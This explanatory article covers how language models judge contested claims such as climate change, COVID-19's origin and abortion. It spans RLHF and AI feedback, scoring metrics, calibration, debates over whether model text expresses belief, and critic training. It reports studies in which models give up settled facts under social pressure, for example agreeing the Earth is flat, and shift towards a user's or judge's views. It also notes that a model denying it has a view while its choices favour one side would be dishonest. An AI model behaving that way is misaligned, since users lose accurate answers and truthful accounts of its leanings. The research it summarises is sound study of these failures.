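# Language models as judges of contested claims, and how critique and debate are used to train them

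## Contested claims, and what a reliable judgement of one would be

A contested claim is one that many people, or informed people, dispute, whether over the facts, how to weigh the evidence, or values. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now judge such claims in two settings. People paste a politician's statement into a chatbot and ask whether it is true. Developers also have one model grade another model's answers during training, so verdicts the public never reads can still affect what later models tell them. Here, a verdict is a decision on a claim or between two answers, and a judge is the person or model that makes it.

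A good verdict is hard to define because contested claims differ in whether they have a known answer. For some, the answer is known but many people reject it. For others, nobody knows the answer, and some may not have the kind of answer that evidence could supply.

### How models produce text and learn from verdicts

Given some text, a language model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get "true" in one run and "mostly true" in another. Developers can lower a setting called temperature to make the draw favour the most likely tokens more strongly. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, although tiny numerical differences between runs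 can still change the result.

The probabilities come from training on a huge body of text, during which developers adjust the model to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This procedure does not separate what is true from what people often write. The survey *RLHF* (2025) points out that a model with only this training writes fluently but does not automatically behave as people would like. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and developers adjust the model towards answers that score well.

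The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those choices. Finally, the reward model scores new answers from the language model, and developers train the language model to score higher while limiting how much it changes.

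Human comparisons are expensive, and they became a bottleneck as models grew. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the score comes from another model's verdict. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Constitutional AI as an early example. In this 2022 method, a model criticises and compares answers according to a written list of principles. RLAIF is still in use. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models argue over a solution and a model judges the debate.

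For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers y₁ to y₂ with the probability that an AI judge does. The trained model inherits any difference between those probabilities. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) summarises the usual view that human feedback is noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback is the reverse. Collecting more comparisons reduces the effect of noise but not of bias, so if a model judge favours one side on abortion, it will still favour that side over a million verdicts.

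In mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer and score it. There is no such check for a contested claim, so a person or a model has to judge it.

### Three kinds of contested claim

Ground truth is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score verdicts. Whether it exists, and where it comes from, depends on the kind of dispute.

Human-caused climate change is an established fact that many people deny. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for the world's governments, concluded in 2023 that human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a report by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, cites studies that put agreement among climate scientists at between 90% and 100%. In its survey of 1,068 American adults, 59% said warming is mostly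 human-caused and 27% attributed it mostly to natural changes. The scientific finding can serve as ground truth here despite the public disagreement.

For everyday political statements, researchers usually use the verdicts of professional fact-checkers as the correct answers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), for instance, scored models against labels from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. Such labels are human judgements on which people can differ, so a model that disagrees with one has not always made a mistake. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) notes that the people who labelled AVeriTeC, a collection of fact-checked claims, agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.619, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

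Experts disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Of 168 scientists who answered the survey in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, most thought a natural spillover from animals more likely, and about a fifth thought a research accident more likely. An expert group advising the World Health Organization also leaned towards spillover, WHO (2025) announced, but China had not shared much of the data the group needed. So researchers have no ground truth to check a model's verdict against, and may never have one. They can instead use a stand-in, such as the spread of expert opinion or a probability. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), forecasters with strong track records put the probability of a natural origin at 74%. A model that answers "probably natural, perhaps three chances in four" agrees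 with informed opinion but could still be wrong, because, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute cautions, expert opinion does not necessarily match the truth. A reliable verdict on such a question expresses a level of confidence that fits the evidence and is updated as new evidence appears.

Whether abortion is morally acceptable is a question of values. *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (Hogenboom-Jones) describes a May 2026 Gallup poll in which 49% of Americans called abortion morally acceptable, 41% called it morally wrong, and 8% said it depends. A poll can establish what people think, but it cannot provide a ground truth for the moral question. The dispute also includes factual claims, which a judge can get right or wrong. For example, Hogenboom-Jones reports that 13 states ban abortion with few exceptions, which anyone can check against the statutes. On the moral question, "reliable"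 can only describe how the judge behaves. A reliable judge would state each side's case in terms that side would accept, give the same answer to campaigners for and against abortion rights, and present value judgements as value judgements.

Real arguments often mix these kinds of question. A dispute over a carbon tax may involve the cause of warming, which is established; the tax's effect on growth, on which economists may differ; and what people alive now owe to later generations, which is a question of values. A judge can fail by misclassifying one of them, for example by presenting the cause of warming as an open question, or in another dispute by presenting the origin of COVID-19 as settled.

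### What reliability consists of

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors require more than good average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from those fields to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It distinguishes four properties from one another and from raw capability: how consistent agents are over repeated runs, how robust they are to changed conditions, how predictable their failures are, and how severe the harm is when they fail. The paper does not test agents on contested claims, but most of its scheme also applies to a judge of claims.

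Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, where there is one. A reliable judge should also give the same verdict when someone repeats the question, rewords it, or swaps the order of two answers. Research on model judges has documented biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers, and the judge's own answers.

High accuracy does not guarantee that kind of steadiness, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, written in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when each model had four tries at every variant and a group counted as correct only if all sixteen answers were correct. If a model with 97% accuracy failed at random, it would get all sixteen right only about 61%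 of the time, so the failures must cluster on particular questions. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the experiment offers little direct evidence about political or scientific disputes.

A verdict should not depend on who asks, but models tend to shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe or want, which is known as sycophancy. A verdict on a factual claim also should not depend on which company trained the model, but at present it often does. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from a fact-checking platform, had five leading models rate 1,000 user-submitted claims on a five-point scale from true to false. The five did not all agree on 63% of the claims. Some of these disagreements may be only between neighbouring points on the scale, but when two models give incompatible verdicts on the same factual claim, at least one is wrong. Agreement would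 not have proved the models right, since they could share an error.

Finally, a judge should decline to decide when the evidence is too thin. DeVerna and colleagues gave their models a "Not Enough Information" option for this purpose. Such an option may not be enough, since *Cherry-pick Override* found that model judges under-use verdicts that take neither side, even when their instructions allow them. A judge can also decline too often. If it declines every hard question, it will look very accurate on the few it answers, so its accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the share of claims it declined.

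### Scoring verdicts: an example with 100 claims

Suppose that of 100 claims, 80 are true and 20 are false. A judge that always answers "true" is perfectly consistent, treats every user alike, and scores 80%, but it misses every false claim. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) calls this effect the "accuracy paradox", in which always giving the most common answer earns a score equal to that answer's share of the test.

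Compare a judge that actually examines the claims. It recognises 60 of the 80 true ones and 15 of the 20 false ones.

| | Always answers "true" | Examines each claim |
|---|---|---|
| True claims judged true (of 80) | 80 | 60 |
| False claims judged false (of 20) | 0 | 15 |
| False positives | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.42 |

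A false positive is a "positive" verdict that is wrong. If "true" is the positive verdict, a false positive is a false claim that the judge accepts. (Researchers who build misinformation detectors often take "false" as the positive verdict, in which case a false positive is a true claim that the detector rejects.) The judge that examines nothing scores higher on plain accuracy, although it accepts four times as many false claims.

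Balanced accuracy removes that advantage. It is the average of a judge's success rate on true claims and its success rate on false claims. The judge that always answers "true" scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, and the other judge scores (75% + 75%) / 2 = 75%. Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that this measure, which he calls macro recall, stays the same when the mix of true and false claims changes, as long as the judge's success rate on each stays fixed.

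Balanced accuracy is stable in this way, but it does not show what share of a judge's rejections are mistakes. Of the 35 claims the careful judge called false, 20 were true. Macro-F1 reflects such mistakes because it also counts how often the judge used each label. The score for each label is twice the number of correct uses, divided by the sum of the times the judge used the label and the times the label was right. The careful judge used "false" 35 times, 15 of them correctly, and 20 claims were actually false, so its score for "false" is 2 × 15 / (35 + 20), or 0.55. Its score for "true" is 0.83. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

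The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures how closely verdicts and ground truth go together, from 1 for perfect agreement down to −1 for perfect disagreement. Write TP and TN for the true and false claims judged correctly, FP for false claims accepted and FN for true claims rejected:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A judge that guesses scores about 0 on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), whatever the mix of claims. For a judge that always answers "true", the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers set the result to 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer the MCC because it is high only when the judge does well on all four counts. Opitz doesn't pick a best measure and advises authors to report more than one, with formulas. The formulas matter because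 two different ones are called macro-F1, and their results can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same verdicts.

Scores also have to be compared with a baseline. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, the standard models, from 2024 and early 2025, got a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 when they worked from memory. By Opitz's analysis, guessing among PolitiFact's six labels can score at most about 0.17, so the weakest of those models did no better than guessing could. However, macro-F1 is harsh on near misses, because it penalizes calling a "mostly true" claim "true" as much as calling it an outright lie.

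### Calibration

All of these measures use only the verdict itself. Many judges also state how confident they are, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right. A judge that attaches 80% confidence to 50 verdicts is well calibrated at that level if 40 of them are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 30 are. Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group verdicts by confidence, measure the size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

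The Brier score is the average, over all verdicts, of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. The overconfident judge scores 0.28. It would have scored 0.24 if it had stated 60%, its real success rate. No other single figure would have done better on those 50 verdicts, so exaggerating confidence does not improve the score.

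Good calibration alone does not make a judge useful. The judge that answers "true" to all 100 claims could attach 80% confidence to every verdict and be perfectly calibrated, but this would not help a reader tell the 20 false claims from the rest. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure discrimination separately, by checking whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures.

Both checks require known outcomes. Nobody can score a 74% probability that COVID-19 had a natural origin until someone establishes the origin, and even then a single result would be weak evidence of whether 74% was the right figure. The best available evidence is the judge's record on questions that have since been settled, which is informative only to the extent that those questions resemble this one.

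## A model's output and its stated opinion

When a language model states how confident it is, the figure is a few randomly drawn tokens and may not reflect anything about the model. The same doubt applies to its verdict. If a chatbot writes that COVID-19 probably came from animals, a reader could take the sentence as the chatbot's opinion, as a summary of what other people think, or as text that might have been different on another run.

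Any text a model produces is an output, but only some outputs are stated opinions. Philosophers disagree about whether any of them are assertions or express beliefs.

| | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Software drew it from the model's probabilities | Any sentence a model writes about COVID-19 |
| Argument for an assigned side | Someone told the model which conclusion to defend | A speech for a laboratory origin, written on request |
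| Assertion | A speaker presents a claim as true and answers for it | A virologist tells a newspaper that the virus came from animals |
| Stated opinion | A model, asked for its own view, presents a claim as what it holds | "I think a natural origin is more likely" |
| Belief | A lasting state that shapes answers, reasoning and choices | Whatever would lead a model to favour a natural origin in every task where it matters |

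One sentence can fit several rows. A model's stated opinion is always sampled text, but it is also an assertion only if someone takes responsibility for it, and it expresses a belief only if something more stable than the sentence underlies it.

### Four hard cases

If a user tells a model to write the best case for a laboratory origin, the result is no better evidence of the model's own view than a defence lawyer's closing speech is of the lawyer's. Debate experiments assign sides in this way on purpose. Writing the argument can still affect what the model says next. In *Kernels of selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write persuasive essays about Vladimir Putin and then asked for its attitudes towards him. Its stated attitudes shifted after it wrote the essays, and shifted more when the prompt gave it an apparent choice of which essay to write. It is therefore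 better to ask for a model's opinion on the laboratory hypothesis in a new conversation, before asking it to argue a side.

If a model plays a virologist in a novel who is certain that the virus escaped, the virologist's lines are fiction. The ordinary assistant may be a character too. The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan explains in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) how a developer can turn a bare language model into a chatbot by adding hidden text that introduces a conversation between a user and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent". The model then continues the script. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two co-authors compare a chatbot to an improvising performer who has not settled on a part in advance, so that many different characters still fit the conversation at any moment. If they are right, asking for the model's "own view" produces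 the view of whichever character the conversation has made likely.

The assistant still differs from the virologist, because developers train it to be the character that answers everyone by default, whereas the virologist exists because one user asked for her. But testers can't always tell which kind of character is answering. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it.

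The other two cases concern confidence. One model answers "yes" in 70 of 100 samples, and another states once that it is 70% confident. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that we cannot safely conclude from either result that the model has a credence (a degree of confidence in a claim) of 70%.

The trouble with counting answers is that the count depends on settings the user controls. A model gives each possible next token k a raw score x, and software converts the scores into probabilities with the temperature T:

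p(k) = e^(x(k)/T) / Σ e^(x(i)/T), summing over all tokens i

Sampling settings can change how often a model gives an answer without changing anything inside the model. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% at a temperature of 1 will answer "yes" about 84% of the time at 0.5 and about 60% at 2. Another common setting, top-p sampling, limits the model's choice to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, "yes" passes it alone, so the model answers "yes" every time.

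As a fix, Keeling and Street suggest setting the temperature to 1, usually the value used in training, and sampling from the full range of tokens. But they find no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies track a credence. There is also reason to doubt that they do, because a person who is 70% sure of something will normally choose "yes" every time when forced to choose between "yes" and "no". Seventy yeses in a hundred look more like the behaviour of someone who has not made up their mind. With only 100 samples, the long-run rate could also easily be anywhere from about 61% to 79%.

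A single "I'm 70% confident" is a stated opinion, but it is poor evidence of a stable one, because the same model might have said 90% if sampled again. If nearly all of 100 runs produced figures between 93% and 97%, Keeling and Street would find it plausible that the model is about 95% sure, though they again want to know what mechanism would connect the reports to the credence. A model could learn to imitate the way careful experts talk about their confidence without having any of its own.

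### Reading the probabilities directly

Researchers who have access to the token probabilities can avoid sampling altogether. They ask whether a claim is true and read off the probability of the token "Yes". The difficulty is that probabilities attach to tokens, while confidence attaches to claims. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so the researcher has to add them in. Some probability goes to irrelevant tokens, so the researcher might then divide by the total for all yes-like and no-like answers:

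credence = P(yes-like) / [P(yes-like) + P(no-like)]

If yes-like tokens have 60% of the probability and no-like tokens 20%, the formula gives 75%. If "probably" has another 15%, the formula ignores it, even though that token also expresses a view about the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a token with the degree of confidence the token expresses. The figures also change when the researcher rewords the question.

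A model's stated answers can also differ from its token probabilities. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, rewrote multiple-choice questions about probability as passages for the model to complete. The models did well on the multiple-choice versions. In the passages, the probabilities they gave to the possible continuations were often far from correct, and irrelevant details such as independent earlier events influenced them. A similar mismatch would be harder to notice on a contested claim, where researchers don't have the known correct probabilities they had in these tasks.

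Such mismatches can have causes other than concealment. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with the output of probes, small programs trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The probes tended to be more accurate, and some researchers had concluded that models lie. Liu and colleagues found that in many cases the probes were simply better calibrated on statements the model was uncertain about.

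### The case that model text is not testimony

People learn most of what they know from what others tell them. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), argues that a model's text cannot take the place of what people tell each other.

1. A person who publicly states that something is true stakes some reputation on it. Listeners keep track of who has been right, and on which subjects.
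2. That person also accepts questions. Listeners can ask for definitions and evidence, and can trace a rumour back to the one witness on whom everyone else was relying.
3. These things matter because listeners want access to the thinking behind the words. Two identical texts deserve different reactions if one came from an investigation and the other from a guess.
4. As of 2025, no such thinking stands behind a model's text. Nobody is running experiments, noticing contradictions or revising an earlier statement.
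5. So model text cannot serve as testimony, and people should not publish it as though someone had written it.

The fourth premise is the most outdated, because models now work as agents that search for sources, run code and revise their work when a test fails. The essay's practical advice does not depend on that premise, because it is aimed mainly at people who post model text under their own names. According to the essay, that text would still not be the poster's testimony even if models turned out to have minds.

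The premise about reputation is stronger, although models do have track records. Researchers publish their accuracy scores, and a company whose chatbot gives bad answers can lose customers. But the record belongs to a product that the company may replace within months, and the chatbot itself has nothing at stake in the conversation. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) make a similar point when they define assertion in *AI Assertion*. They argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition. A model trained further for correctness may meet it, but still fails the second.

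Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, rejects the view that the company makes the assertion through its chatbot, arguing that people cannot make sense of their exchanges with chatbots without holding the chatbot itself responsible. On this view, either chatbots do not really speak or the notion of responsibility has to become broader. *Chatting with Bots* looks for a middle position and classes chatbots as "proto-assertors". Marsili thinks that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict.

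People may be able to learn from a model's output whether a claim is true without settling this dispute. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends one of the most sceptical positions, that models lack the intentions their words would need to have literal meaning, but it accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from those words. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe and connects it with the way people learn from scientific instruments. People trust a thermometer, which has no reputation to lose, because others have checked it against known temperatures.

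The comparison works only where researchers can check a model's verdicts in the same way, and they can't do that for the origin of COVID-19 or the morality of abortion. On those questions, someone reading human testimony would rely instead on the speaker's reasoning and integrity, which the LessWrong essay finds missing in models.

### Whether models believe anything

Shanahan compares two answers to the question of which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob, a human, replies that he thinks it is Burundi. He knows that another person asked, he means to inform her, and he could check a map or ask someone who has been there. A simple chatbot gives the same answer because its underlying model has computed which words are likely to follow the question. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing where Burundi is. In his view, the chatbot does not intend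 to inform anyone and has no beliefs "properly speaking".

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says he did not mean by this that a program which predicts tokens could never believe anything, as many readers thought. He asks when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks its original use is for situations in which someone finds something out and then acts differently. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a chatbot that only produces text cannot. The word fits better as systems gain the ability to see images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot.

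By that standard, a present-day agent that looks up temperature records before giving its verdict on global warming is closer to believing in it than the chatbots of 2022 were. The ability to look things up brings an agent less close to a belief about the origin of COVID-19, because the data that would settle the question are not available. For a question of values there may be nothing to observe, although humans hold moral beliefs in the same situation.

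### Stable answers that guide action

Many philosophers and researchers think behaviour is enough to attribute beliefs to a system, at least for practical purposes. According to interpretivism, a system believes something if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its actions well. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the same test but calls a state that passes it a "quasi-belief", leaving open whether it is a real belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

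A stated opinion needs less than any of these. If a model gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question, supports it with reasons, and makes choices that fit it, a user can rely on the answer roughly as they would rely on an adviser's opinion, whatever is happening inside the model. The condition about choices is the hardest to meet, because a model could learn to say consistent things that have no connection with what it does.

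Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested that connection in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. For every case they asked 16 separate questions. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rough assessment, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

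Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability is above one third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Someone who only wants to maximise the expected result should use the same probability threshold in all three cases. In general, when a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(r + 1).

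Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number z between 0 and 1, inferred for each case from some of a model's answers, could predict the rest. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision they assumed that

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b are fixed for each kind of decision and b is positive, so that a higher z always makes the action more likely. The restriction matters, since a sufficiently flexible formula could fit any behaviour at all, however incoherent.

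For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They stayed accurate for kinds of instruction and subject areas not used to fit the formula. Predictions for the weaker models were much less accurate, and many of those models had a higher threshold for acting when the decision was framed as a bet. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

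The result also bears on Keeling and Street's doubts about a model's reports of its own confidence. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This supports the claim that a capable model's stated probability usually fits its choices. It does not refute Keeling and Street, who take researchers to be making the stronger claim that models have mental states like human ones. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models believe anything. None of the three areas involved a public controversy or a question of values, so the experiment does not show whether the fit is as close on those topics.

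In part of their experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had written. A view that a model reaches after reasoning therefore belongs partly to that conversation, and a user who starts again may get a different view. Chalmers argues for a similar position, suggesting that people talk to an entity tied to a thread of conversation.

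### Stability under rewording and pressure

Rewording a question is the mildest test of whether a model's answers are stable. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Moore and colleagues that asked models the same questions in different words, languages and formats. The models were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics and less consistent on controversial ones.

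In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 moral dilemmas and opinion questions to GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. They took each model's most frequent answer over five runs, then paraphrased the questions and kept only the 145 on which all four models held their position. On more than half of the questions, at least one model changed sides because of the wording.

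Pressure from the user is a harder test. Models trained on human preferences tend towards sycophancy, probably because the people who compared answers liked agreement. Sokol and colleagues wanted to know whether even the most secure facts would survive a determined user. They chose five false statements: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. Each conversation began with the model rejecting the statement. The researchers then tried several kinds of pressure, and none of it included evidence about the claim itself:

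- appeals to friendship and trust
- arguments that a model has only training data and so knows nothing
- attempts to turn the model's earlier concessions against it
- complaints about the way it was arguing

All eight models available in October 2025 gave in on every statement, typically within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed that the Earth is flat after an appeal to be vulnerable with the user. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the personal appeals but gave in later in the conversation. They usually did so after conceding that they could not independently validate their own reasoning, then applying that doubt to the fact in question.

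A model counted as having given way if it suspended judgement or endorsed the falsehood in even one of five runs. The researchers also adapted their approach until something worked. The study therefore shows that each model could be made to fail, but not how often an ordinary user would manage it. The researchers did not try the same script on people, some of whom might also say that the Earth is flat to end the conversation. They excluded openly hypothetical answers, but an answer can be role-play without being labelled as such.

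Even so, the pattern of failures is informative, because the models defended a fact while they had a rebuttal and abandoned it when they had none left. A person who cannot answer a clever sceptic usually still believes that 2 + 2 = 4. Sokol and colleagues argue that the models instead treated settled facts the way people treat contested claims.

Making models more stubborn would not solve the problem by itself. A good judge of the COVID-19 question should change its answer if a new virus sample turns up, but not if the user merely sounds annoyed. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier tests by Wilie and colleagues in which even large models performed close to chance at revising conclusions after receiving new information. The models sometimes changed their conclusions too readily and sometimes kept them when the evidence required a change.

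Sokol and colleagues cite company documents saying that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on synthetic data about user pushback. It is unknown whether such training explains the improvement between October and February, or whether the resistance extends to kinds of pressure that the training did not cover.

### Arguing for and against a prior view

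Carro and colleagues used their 145 remaining questions to study what happens when a model argues against its own answer. They gave each judge a personality likely to conflict with the model's answer. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. Before each session, they told the model about the judge it would have to persuade, and the model then chose which side to defend.

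When given a description of such a judge, all four models often abandoned their earlier answer and chose the judge's side. They rarely did so without the description. Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but the models were asked which position they preferred to defend, and picking the easier side is a sensible tactic for a debater who has been told to win. The side a model chooses is therefore a poor guide to its opinion, and a switch of sides doesn't show that the opinion changed.

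A different judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, evaluated the sessions and was instructed to be objective. The models argued both for and against their earlier answers, either debating an opponent or answering the judge's questions alone. All four won more often when defending their original answer. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The case for debate as a training method depends on that idea.

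The experiment cannot exclude the simpler explanation that the judge may have shared the debaters' original views. Language models learn from similar text, and most people would agree on many of the dilemmas. If the judge already favoured one side, that side would win more often whoever argued for it. The judge picked the same side of a given question in about 78% to 86% of sessions, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior views played a substantial role.

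A further comparison makes the simpler explanation more likely. GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, without knowing which matched the model's earlier answer. It preferred the arguments against that answer, rating them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence. If models argued badly for views they did not hold, GPT-5 should have preferred the arguments that matched the earlier answer. A polished argument on a question of values is therefore not evidence that the model would give the same answer when asked directly.

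### Acknowledging a belief and checking a claim

A sycophantic model presents the user's opinion as its own. Models also make the opposite mistake, correcting a claim when the user only wanted them to acknowledge that someone believes it. James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models, according to the Nature Asia press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief that the user stated in the first person than a true one, and often corrected the user instead. When the belief belonged to a third person, as in "Mary believes that...", the drop was only 1.6%.

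A reply at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, attributes much of this to a misunderstanding of the task. An explicit instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%. Accuracy also depended on how the belief was worded. In an August 2026 version of the work, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, models were 50 points more accurate on true claims than on false ones when the wording was "I vaguely remember", but 14 points more accurate on false claims when it was "I seriously doubt". So a model that fails to confirm a user's belief may still understand that the user holds it. One way to separate the two questions is to ask the model first what the user believes and then whether it is true.

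### What a refusal shows

Developers can train a model to decline when a user asks for its opinion on abortion or an election. Reinforcement learning rewards the refusal based on the words of the reply, so the model can learn to refuse without losing whatever leads it to favour one side in other tasks.

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its decisions alone and used it to predict the probabilities the model went on to state. A researcher could use the same approach to check whether a model that declines to state probabilities still has a view, by asking it to choose between two policies, grade essays on both sides, or advise people in situations where the disputed question matters. If one inferred leaning predicted all of those choices, the model would have a view in the sense that matters to the people relying on it, whatever it said when asked. Carro and colleagues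 found similar regularities in how models responded to moral dilemmas. For example, the models consistently chose obeying the law over keeping a promise.

Forcing a model to choose between two answers can also make it appear to hold a view. It may consistently pick the same answer because of how the question is worded. Measurements of political slant carry the same risk. The choices are better evidence of a view when they agree across tasks that have little in common apart from the disputed question.

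How a model words a refusal also matters. "I'd rather not take a side" describes what the model will do and is accurate if the model then takes no side, whereas "I have no opinion" is a claim about the model itself and could be false. Keeling and Street quote Anthropic researchers, who wrote in 2021 that a model should be "honest about itself and its internal state". A model does not meet that standard if it denies having a view while its choices consistently favour one side.

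## How models are trained to find faults

A verdict is easier to trust when it comes with reasons that someone can check. Developers train models called critics to supply some of these reasons by explaining what is wrong with an answer or argument. Whether this helps with contested claims depends largely on who or what decides whether an objection is correct.

Suppose someone argues that anyone can see from the size of an eruption that volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than people do, so people cannot be causing global warming.

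| | Example | What it shows, if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | "The size of an eruption doesn't tell you how much carbon dioxide is in it." | The argument is badly supported, though volcanoes might still emit more |
| Refutation | "Scientists have estimated both, and people emit many times as much as volcanoes." | The claim about volcanoes is false |
| Rebuttal | "Those estimates leave out volcanoes on the sea floor." | The refutation fails, and the claim about volcanoes is open again |

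A rebuttal is a reply to an objection. This one is wrong, because the estimates include undersea volcanoes.

People often defend true claims badly, so a sound critique does not settle a dispute. If someone cites one hot summer as proof that humans are warming the planet, a critic is right to object, even though the claim is true. A judge that treated every sound critique as a refutation would reject established facts whenever their defenders argued carelessly.

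Critic training usually follows the same steps:

1. A model writes an answer.
2. The critic reads the question and the answer and writes one or more objections.
3. A person, a program or another model checks whether the objections hold.
4. Developers adjust the critic towards objections that held. In some methods they also adjust the model that wrote the answer.

The third step is the hard one for contested claims, since no program can test them the way it tests code.

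### Recognising a fault and stating it

Early critique models learned by imitating critiques written by people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected human critiques of summaries and trained OpenAI models to write similar critiques. Each summary covered one aspect of a short story, an encyclopedia entry or a web article.

The researchers then asked participants to list the faults in new summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they put in. Participants found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The help did not seem to make them gullible, since the summaries' writers accepted about the same share of participants' objections in both conditions (71% and 73%).

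The same model could also score whether a summary had any flaw. Saunders and colleagues used this score to test whether the model could detect faults that it did not state in its critiques. They had it write two summaries, then chose between them either by the score or by how severe people judged the fault named in each summary's critique to be. The score picked better answers than the critiques did for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse ones for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The gap on summaries was about the same for small and large models.

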